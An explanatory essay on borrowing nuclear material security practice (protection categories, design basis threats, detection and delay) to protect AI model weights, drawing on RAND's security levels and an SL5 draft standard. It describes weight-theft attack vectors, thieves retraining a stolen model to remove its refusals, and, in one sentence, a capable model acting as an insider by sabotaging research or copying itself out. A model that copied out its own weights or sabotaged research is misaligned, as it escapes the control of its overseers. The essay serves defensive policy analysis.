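# Nuclear material security as a model for protecting AI model weights

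## What nuclear material and model weights are, and why they are compared

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material, and the sites that hold it, from theft and sabotage. States have developed it since the 1970s through a convention, technical guidance, aid programmes and a series of summits, largely out of fear that a terrorist group could steal enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Some writers on AI policy now propose drawing on that experience to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start by pointing out that bomb-usable uranium and a file of weights are both compact and very expensive to produce, and that a thief who steals either one avoids that expense.

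### Highly enriched uranium and plutonium

A nuclear explosion is a runaway chain reaction. A heavy atomic nucleus splits and releases energy and neutrons, and the neutrons split more nuclei. Few substances can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode, and weapon builders have used only two elements for this, uranium and plutonium.

Bunn and Wier (2006) explain in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* that mined uranium cannot be used in a bomb because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so raising the share of uranium-235 (enrichment) requires a technically demanding industrial plant. Uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium, or HEU. Weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent but can use less, and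 the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged about 80 per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel before it can be used in a weapon.

Bunn and Wier judge that a terrorist group could do neither of these things, which make up most of the work of building a bomb. They cite the US Department of Defense, which attributed 90 per cent of the overall difficulty of making a nuclear weapon to producing the material and noted that more than 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget was spent on this. A group that wants a bomb therefore has to get material that a state has already made.

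Bunn and Wier quote sceptics who say that a terrorist group with nuclear material still could not build a bomb, and who point to Iraq, which spent heavily for years and never got one. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent the money mainly on making material, so its failure is weak evidence about a group that already has the material. A state also wants a safe, efficient and reliable weapon that a missile or an aircraft can carry, while a terrorist group could settle for one crude device in a truck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities* presents the task as harder. It too calls acquiring the material the single most difficult step, but it lists other daunting ones, such as recruiting experts across many disciplines and obtaining specialised equipment. There is little track record to settle the question. Al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear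 weapons, and Bunn and Wier found no sign that either had assembled the necessary capabilities.

Material is therefore the main obstacle, though perhaps not the only serious one. Specialists have held this view for twenty years. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a study from a Vienna disarmament centre, call access to material the main bottleneck for a non-state group. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts access to material with nuclear knowledge, which it does not consider the main barrier.

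Protection of HEU concentrates on the places that hold it because a thief is more likely to succeed once the material has left the building. The metal is so dense that the sixty-odd kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb would fit in a one-gallon container. It is also so weakly radioactive that workers routinely handle it by hand, and border detectors have trouble finding it behind even modest shielding.

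### Model weights

A large AI model works by performing a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. The trained model's abilities are contained in its weights and its architecture, which determines how the weights fit together.

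RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight security set the field's vocabulary, focused on protecting weights because they are the product of expensive computing power, data, and improvements in training methods. Someone without the weights would have to assemble all of those inputs again to reproduce them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

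Developers of the leading closed models do not publish file sizes, but models with downloadable weights give a fair idea of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, placed it just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. A user's post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, put the download at about 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight. That fits on a portable drive sold for home backups. RAND still considers the size helpful to defenders, because a transfer of terabytes out of a data centre is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a short document. However, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying such a file is trivial if the connection to it is not throttled.

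According to RAND, a thief who has stolen a model's weights also needs its architecture and the computing hardware to run it. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The hardware consists of GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once, with enough fast memory to hold the weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a set of installation instructions for a large Chinese open-weight model, gives a file size of about 832 gibibytes and lists a single server with eight H200 chips as sufficient to run it. The user who examined Kimi K3 also arrived at eight chips, of a newer type. Such servers are expensive, but companies and universities buy them, and others rent them out.

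Running a stolen model takes the skills of an engineer who runs models on servers for a living. The chip-maker supplies setup instructions for open models, but the engineer would have to work out the setup for a stolen closed model unaided, which would take time. This is still far easier than turning uranium into a working bomb. Hardware limits how widely the model can be used. A criminal group with one server can serve itself and a few customers, while a state with its own data centres could run thousands of copies.

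A developer normally trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors how customers use it. A thief who has the weights can run the model unmonitored and remove the refusals with further training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect adversaries to strengthen a stolen model in harmful fields. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could pass the model, without its refusals, on to others at scale.

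Whether model weights have been stolen depends partly on what counts as theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak by someone who already had the file is not a break-in, but it makes the file just as public. Nuclear security treats insiders who carry material out and burglars who break in as parts of the same problem, and there is good reason to do the same for model weights.

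### Five kinds of control at one plant

Nuclear material is subject to several different systems of control, which proposals about AI often treat as one. For example, several of these systems would apply to a plant that makes research reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium (HEU) in a country without nuclear weapons.

Nuclear security includes the fences, guards, staff vetting and computer defences meant to stop an outsider or an employee from stealing the uranium or sabotaging the plant. The country itself is responsible for these measures. Safeguards are meant to detect whether the government is diverting its own material to a weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that both applies safeguards and issues guidance on security, measure the uranium and check the books. The guards can't be relied on to prevent such diversion, since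 they work for the government or take its orders. Safety deals with accidents, such as workers starting a chain reaction by mistakenly bringing too much highly enriched uranium (HEU) together in one place. Export control applies before the uranium arrives, when a supplier country decides whether to license the shipment. Arms control concerns the weapons of the nuclear powers and affects this plant only indirectly, if at all. It is also in poor shape, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 and, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, nothing replaced it.

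Nuclear security differs from safeguards in that a state can guard its material strictly while refusing all international inspection. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. International safeguards covered the roughly 4 tonnes of HEU in countries without nuclear weapons and 3.8 tonnes in France, together well under one per cent of the world's HEU. Most of the rest is in weapons or in stocks available for them, which international inspectors do not visit but which still need guarding.

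### Why not an "IAEA for AI"?

The best-known proposal to borrow from nuclear governance is for an international agency that would oversee AI as the IAEA oversees nuclear technology. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson trace the public debate to spring 2023. They name Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI commentators Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the supporters, and several nuclear specialists among the opponents. The opponents replied that AI systems spread far more easily than nuclear technology, that software is elusive, and that the paths from AI to disaster are less well understood than those to nuclear war. Backovsky and Bryson defend the idea by pointing out that computation needs buildings, chips and electricity, and that the IAEA works because it combines technical skill with political independence.

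Most of that dispute is about safeguards, under which an inspecting agency checks on the holder of a technology. Safeguards work only if states first agree on what the holder must not do and then admit foreign inspectors. Protection against theft is different because the holder wants to keep the weights and the thief is a third party. A government can raise its domestic security standards without foreign inspections. The objection that outsiders cannot monitor software is also much weaker when whoever does the monitoring owns the computers.

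*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes licensing certain bodies to hold a jointly trained model and monitoring them so that they do not copy it or pass it on, much as inspectors watch power plants for diverted fuel. This is a safeguards system in the strict sense because it guards against misuse by the licensee itself. A company that decides to publish its weights would pose a similar problem, since nuclear security offers little protection against a holder who gives the material away.

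### The argument from analogy

Stated step by step, the case for borrowing from nuclear security runs as follows.

1. The item to be protected carries most of the cost of a dangerous capability.
2. A theft from one holder endangers everyone, including people in other countries.
3. Holders left to themselves spend too little on protection.
4. Adequate protection is feasible.
5. Therefore states should agree on a common minimum of protection.

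The comparison holds up well on cost, and the case for weights may even be stronger, because a thief who steals highly enriched uranium (HEU) must still build the bomb, while weights are close to a finished product. It is less clear which weights are dangerous. Any HEU can be used in a bomb if there is enough of it, but many models could leak and cause only financial loss to their owners. RAND's study therefore excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure. The argument applies to models above some threshold of harm, and scientists are still working out how to measure where a given model falls.

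Hendrycks and colleagues base the claim about shared danger on states' interest in self-preservation. They say the United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material because no one gains when terrorists obtain it, and they expect rivals to reason the same way about AI chips and weights. This argument is strongest for theft by terrorists and criminals. When the likely thief is a rival government, that government may see a successful theft as a gain, so the common interest is weaker.

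A company has a commercial reason to guard its model weights, its most valuable asset, but it weighs only its own loss when deciding how much to spend. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital network or make a pathogen, most of the damage falls on other people, so the company would spend too little. RAND concluded in 2024 that sufficient security would take investment well beyond what the industry was on course to make. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 of RAND's five security levels and estimated that the top level could take five years of research and development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have publicly committed to defences against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments at all. None of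 these sources is based on an audit inside the companies, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but the same incentive to underspend exists with pollution and other industrial risks.

People who want model weights protected disagree about how much security is feasible. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that anything is very hard to secure against a sophisticated state, which needs to succeed only once, but still thinks weights are a good target for protection. One practical reason, from RAND, is that most people who use a model in their work never need to read the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that return the model's answers without allowing a copy. A later RAND study describes algorithmic insights as much harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep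 weights in one place. Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower implausible. They would aim to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, because the higher goal would take years and drive out the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. Advocates therefore mean different things by "adequate" security, and an agreement between states would have to settle on one meaning.

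Even if all four premises are accepted, the conclusion also depends on dangerous weights being held in more than one country. If a single state held them all, national regulation would be enough. Kimi K3 ranks just behind the leading American models, which suggests that this condition is already close to being met, though theft is not a concern for that model because Moonshot AI published its weights.

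There are three objections to the whole argument. First, a thief can easily copy weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and no one can be sure of recovering every copy. Second, private firms hold the weights, while states or operators under close state control hold nearly all the HEU and separated plutonium. Third, training a model requires no rare material, so a determined actor may train a comparable model or download an open one instead of stealing weights.

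### What the literature on the analogy covers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a handbook chapter from Uppsala University, systematically reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched two academic databases, arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and found more in the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that aim mainly at insight into AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations for AI, or only propose extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

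The works fall into four areas. Some cover the early years of the bomb, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and the failed 1946 Baruch Plan for international control. Others apply ideas such as deterrence to strategy between rival powers. A large group covers international institutions and agreements, including the "IAEA for AI" and doubts about how anyone would verify a treaty on software. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation, including nuclear regulators, liability law and accident reporting.

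Hatz's main argument is that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close likeness, which answers the common complaint that the domains are too different to compare. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing a strategic situation, including how AI differs from it. It also provides warnings. For example, the rejection of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid schemes that lock in one country's lead. Finally, it widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

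This reasoning is partly persuasive, but a test that counts both fitting and misfitting precedents as useful is hard to fail. It also does little to support the argument above. Proposing a common minimum of protection modelled on an existing regime is an attempt to transfer policy, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires close similarity, so the differences have to be examined one mechanism at a time.

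Few of the 43 works attempt this for theft. In Hatz's account, the subject comes up mostly in passing. Hendrycks and colleagues include the security of weights in a wider strategy. Jeffrey Ding studies when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals, and another paper uses cybersecurity at nuclear facilities as a case for designing AI audits. Toby Ord comes nearest when he concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even under wartime secrecy, but he is concerned with ideas, which RAND considers the hardest part to contain. The search may explain some of the gap, since the terms Hatz names include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" but not "nuclear security" or "physical protection". Still, Lackner and Kara report little contact between nuclear security experts and AI developers before their own meetings in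 2025, and those meetings dealt with the reverse problem, whether an AI model could help someone rob or sabotage a nuclear site.

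## Setting the level of protection by the harm and the attacker

States follow a graded approach to guarding nuclear material, in which protection rises with the harm a thief could do, because guarding every gram as strictly as a finished bomb would cost too much. They also specify which attackers the protection must stop. Protecting model weights requires the same two decisions. RAND's security levels describe the attackers in detail, but there is no agreed way to rank models by the harm their theft could do.

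### Three categories of nuclear material

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM) divides material into three categories, and Category I gets the strictest protection. The limits below come from the convention's second annex, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), printed in English.

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
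|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | less than 2 kg, more than 500 g | 500 g or less, more than 15 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | less than 5 kg, more than 1 kg | 1 kg or less, more than 15 g |

The uranium row is based on the mass of uranium-235 alone. Suppose a research reactor keeps 12 kilograms of fresh uranium fuel enriched to 45 per cent. It holds 12 × 0.45 = 5.4 kilograms of uranium-235, which puts the store in Category I. At 40 per cent enrichment, the same amount of fuel would contain 4.8 kilograms and fall into Category II.

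A laboratory with 1.2 kilograms of separated plutonium has a Category II stock, unless another laboratory on the site has the same amount. The Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) apply the thresholds to the total amount of each substance, so the two laboratories together would hold 2.4 kilograms and need Category I protection.

The category also depends on how much work a thief would still have to do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same table, and its *Appendix M to Part 110* puts uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent no higher than Category II, whatever the quantity. Canada likewise keeps spent reactor fuel out of Category I even when it contains many kilograms of plutonium, because a thief would still have to separate the plutonium. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* bases the ranking on the material's risk and its potential for direct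 use in a clandestine nuclear explosive.

Material in a higher category must meet specific extra requirements. Under the convention's transport rules, which the NRC (1987) copied into its own regulations, a Category I shipment travels under constant surveillance by escorts who can quickly reach a response force. For a large shipment of natural uranium, the sender only has to give advance notice and get confirmation that it arrived.

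The Category I threshold is far below the sixty-odd kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. This leaves a margin for more efficient bomb designs and for a thief who steals from several sites.

### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a state's official description of the attackers that a protection system must be able to defeat. Operators need one because knowing that a store is in Category I is not enough to determine whether to prepare for two burglars or a platoon. A state authority, usually the nuclear regulator with help from the police and intelligence services, writes the description, and the operator designs the walls, alarms and guard force to match. In the United States, the NRC writes one for commercial plants and the Department of Energy writes another for weapons sites.

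The NRC publishes an outline of its description of the attackers. They have military training, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may split into several teams. They may bring a vehicle bomb, and an employee may help them. The description also covers an insider acting alone and a cyber attack. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret, because a group that knew how many people a plant could hold off would bring more.

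The NRC has made the attacker it describes more capable over time. It added a truck bomb in 1994, after the first attack on the World Trade Center. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger adversary, and in 2007 it wrote the changes, including the cyber attack, into its rules. The Department of Energy also strengthened the attacker in its own description more than once in those years.

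Recent incidents show that further changes are needed. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes how an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium in 2014. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. In 2019, hackers attacked the Kudankulam plant in India.

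According to NTI, insiders took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. Yet the IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection date from 2011 and cover insiders only briefly, and the agency has only now begun to revise them. A description of the threats to AI would need updating far more often.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND's 2024 study contains the closest equivalent for model weights. It describes five grades of attacker where a nuclear regulator describes one, and all of it is public. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, tampering by suppliers and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180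 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions of the five grades. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the attacker with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
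| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion |

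The figures for SL3 are for a criminal group. An insider has far less money and expertise but already has access. RAND puts both at the same level because stopping either costs about the same.

To decide which protections belong at which level, the researchers asked experts to score each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Protections against a vector start at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for it. Eight of the vectors scored 1 for the three weaker grades and higher for at least one of the two state grades, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out protections against them.

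A company at SL1 uses standard products, such as multi-factor login and a commercial cloud. At SL2 it keeps the weights only on servers, tracks the copies and pays outsiders to test its defences. At SL3 it adds a programme against insider threats and software interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them. At SL4 it builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of software and vets its investors. At SL5 it stores weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection, and supervises everyone who enters.

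RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A capable state may know of many software flaws that no one else has found, and could use them to get through several layers at once.

The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, and a company at that level has no dedicated defence against them. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for such a company. The nuclear record supports this concern, since insiders took part in nearly every known theft of nuclear material.

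RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Many of the national security experts said most such operations never become public, so there is little public evidence to settle the disagreement. RAND therefore thinks its own scores may understate the threat.

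A nuclear regulator's rules specify the protection required for each category of material. RAND covers only the attackers and does not specify which models need SL3 and which need SL5. It presents its lists of measures as guidance for security teams, not as a complete standard.

### From levels to controls and buildings

In the summer of 2026 RAND published more detailed plans for two of the levels. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) contains 262 security controls against 31 attack vectors that the researchers consider highly feasible. They adapted the controls from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and designed them so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to twelve months. An auditor can check each control on the list, but would find it much harder to check whether a company meets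 a general aim such as stopping crime syndicates.

No comparable short programme exists for SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. They want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to it for internal work than for sale to customers.

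The draft calls for a network that may link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building, run only code that the company has tested and signed, and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Researchers can run experiments elsewhere on the network, but they cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Anything too large for the outgoing link has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres.

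They deliberately start with the requirements that take longest to meet, beginning with buildings. The rooms follow the American government's standards for handling secret intelligence, with continuous walls, no windows unless safety codes require them, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and shielding against radio signals that could leak data. Adding all this to a finished data centre at short notice isn't practical.

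Chips also take years to develop, so a company that wants more secure ones has to approach the makers while they are still planning the design. The draft calls for AI processors that keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor and deny access even to the host computer that controls it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip-makers do not design against physical attack.

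Staff screening and monitoring are the last item that takes a company a long time to set up. The draft sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier may enter protected areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A company also has no access to the records that a government uses to vet its own officials.

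The draft also covers the risk that a capable model, unlike uranium or plutonium, may itself act as an insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), also from August, has a narrower scope. It presents a design for an SL5 building that runs trained models but does no training. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It uses mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components do exactly what the specification requires.

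RAND believes that operators could build such a centre now with proven technology, though in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The difference is largely that the operator accepts limited connections, fixed software and access for only a few people. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit a company that serves millions of customers and changes its models every few weeks. The design exists only on paper so far, and RAND's next step is a detailed design and a prototype.

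### What level developers have reached

Developers do not publish a security level that outsiders have verified. The public estimates cover the whole industry and come from people who work with the companies or study them.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that this was her own assessment and that no one had stated it publicly. The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier also put most of them at SL2 or SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, describes the security of frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

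The estimates may reflect real progress between 2025 and 2026, or they could be different guesses about the same situation. The people making them may well talk to each other. A company with most of the SL3 measures in place may still have one serious gap, and RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another. In August 2026, RAND evidently still saw a need for a programme to take a company to SL3 within a year.

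Sources agree more about state attackers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report which found that neither existing data centres nor AI developers could stop a state from stealing weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, also concludes that data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

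Companies' own commitments show what security they plan to have. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their policies since, and a company's actual security can be better than its promises.

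A nuclear operator also keeps most details of its security secret, but a regulator with legal powers sees them. Nevo proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which American intelligence and military cyber units would carry out quarterly mock attacks using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and the credentials of real employees.

### What would be the kilogram of a model?

To copy the category table, a regulator would need a measure for models to replace the kilograms used for nuclear material. The main candidates are the computation used in training, the cost of training and the model's measured capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a useful test case because outsiders have published estimates for it.

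Training computation is the easiest measure to apply. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can prepare the right protection in advance. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so it would be in the top class under the European threshold but not under the Californian one. The boundaries in the convention's table are also somewhat arbitrary, but they are within a small factor of the amount of material a bomb needs, whereas nobody can yet say how many operations make a model dangerous.

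The computation needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer two years after GPT-4 could match it with one eighth of the computation, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model could do the same harm but would fall below both thresholds. A regulator could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then cover more and more harmless models.

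Cost has the same weakness. If the threshold for the top class were, say, $50 million, GPT-4 would be in it, since it reportedly cost $78 million. An equally capable model trained with one eighth of the computation at the same prices would cost about $10 million and fall below the threshold. Cost also depends on things unrelated to danger, such as electricity prices and how much a company spends on failed runs. It is a fair guide only to what the owner would lose in a theft.

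Measured capability is the closest of these measures to the harm itself, and developers already use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. METR's original 2024 study found that every policy it examined had capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. GPT-4 would probably have ranked low on such a scale, since OpenAI's tests in early 2024 found that it gave people at most a mild benefit on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. The same model is therefore in the top class by cost, in or out of that class by computation, and probably near the bottom by capability.

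Capability is harder to measure than the mass of plutonium. Two teams that test the same model may get different results, because the results depend on the tools they give it, how skilfully they prompt it and whether they retrain it first, as a thief would. A developer also can't test a model until it has done at least some of the training, and by then the weights already exist. RAND suggests applying strict protection by default to potentially risky models until someone has assessed them. For a large training run, the amount of computation could be a good basis for the initial level of protection, which the developer would raise or lower after testing. The thresholds in law would then matter less, because they would decide only who has to test.

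Even with good measurements, twelve companies' separate policies do not add up to a common category table like Annex II, because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides what security each threshold requires.

Classifying a model is also difficult because the right class depends on other models. A thief gains only the capabilities that the stolen model has beyond those of models anyone can download. In March 2023 GPT-4 was ahead of every downloadable model, so stealing it would have given a thief new capabilities. By 2026 Kimi K3, whose weights are public, ranked close behind models several generations newer than GPT-4. Stealing GPT-4 today would therefore give a thief almost nothing new, although its weights have not changed.

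Nuclear material does not become safer to leave unguarded when another country produces HEU. Five kilograms of uranium-235 from 1980 are still in Category I. A category system for weights would need regular reviews that move models down as public ones catch up, at a speed that depends on how far public models lag. Reviewers would also have to compare specific dangerous abilities, because a public model can match a closed one on general tests and still be much worse at, for example, finding software flaws.

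A plant can sometimes leave Category I by shipping part of its stock elsewhere, but a developer gains no security by storing complete copies of a model in more places. Each copy is as dangerous as the original and gives a thief another place to steal it from. The principle of graded protection therefore carries over to weights, but the table would have to be based on capability and revised every few months.

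### When the attacker is a foreign state

Nuclear regulators don't normally ask private operators to defeat a foreign state. An American rule from the 1960s excuses reactor operators from defending against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. The armed forces are responsible for that defense. NTI likewise describes threats from states as outside the IAEA's traditional concerns, though it argues that wartime attacks on nuclear plants have made this division hard to maintain.

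The division makes sense for nuclear plants because a foreign army that storms one has started a war, and few governments would do that to steal uranium. But stealing model weights is ordinary espionage. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. If AI regulators copied the nuclear exemption, they would leave out foreign states, which are the most capable thieves and probably among the most interested.

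A private company probably could not meet such a threat alone. RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies, and notes that attackers have breached American intelligence agencies as well as Google and Microsoft. Nevo found no facility that could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a capable state.

Companies lack some of the legal authority that governments have. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff tiers as the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but leave open whether private vetting can be enough against a state willing to spend years placing or recruiting an employee. Governments could do the vetting, but Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry and poorly suited to its many foreign staff. She also expects that engineers would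 refuse to move to remote sites and that strictly compartmentalizing information would slow their work too much.

Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centres and run them with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars and would start with small pilot sites that only run models. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, separately recommends that defence, intelligence and standards bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. A government that runs the building can supply guards, intelligence and vetting. It can also decide who uses the models, and a company may object to that as much as to theft.

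Better security makes an attack more expensive even if it falls short of SL5. Thiergart thinks this is very valuable even if it doesn't stop the strongest attackers. RAND is more cautious about judging a system by what it would cost to break into, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. Tighter security would still force such a state to use its rarest methods and risk exposing them, so it would have to choose its targets more carefully. A company that can't keep a state out could also try to detect the intrusion early and slow the copying of the weights.

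## Detecting, delaying and stopping a theft in progress

Designers of nuclear stores assume that a determined thief can get through any barrier eventually, so they combine barriers with alarms and guards. Their rule is that the barriers remaining after detection must delay the thief for longer than the guards need to arrive. The rule also works for model weights if a limit on outgoing data replaces the barriers, but a company that sells access to its model has trouble keeping that limit low.

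### The race between the thief and the guards

The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* divides protection into detection, delay and response. Detection starts when a sensor goes off or a guard notices something odd, and it is complete only when someone has checked the cause and found a real intrusion. Delay comes mainly from walls, doors and locks. During the response, guards intercept and defeat the thief. In separate guidance on evaluating these systems, the IAEA counts the time guards spend checking the alarm, passing on the message and travelling as part of the response time.

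Suppose a thief must complete five steps to rob a uranium store, and the guards need 10 minutes to respond after a sensor goes off. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Minutes needed | Minutes of work left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the fence | 1 | 15 |
| Cross the yard | 1 | 14 |
| Break through the building door | 4 | 13 |
| Break into the vault | 6 | 9 |
| Take the uranium and leave | 3 | 3 |

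If a sensor detects the thief as he enters the yard, he has 14 minutes of work left and the guards arrive with 4 minutes to spare. If the only sensor is on the vault, he has 9 minutes left and the guards arrive a minute after he leaves.

If the operator keeps that single sensor on the vault but replaces the fence with a wall that takes 11 minutes to get through, the theft takes 25 minutes instead of 15. But the alarm doesn't sound until 16 minutes in, when the thief still has only 9 minutes of work left, so the wall hasn't helped and the guards are again a minute late. Either a sensor on the old fence or a vault door that took two minutes longer to break would have let the guards arrive in time.

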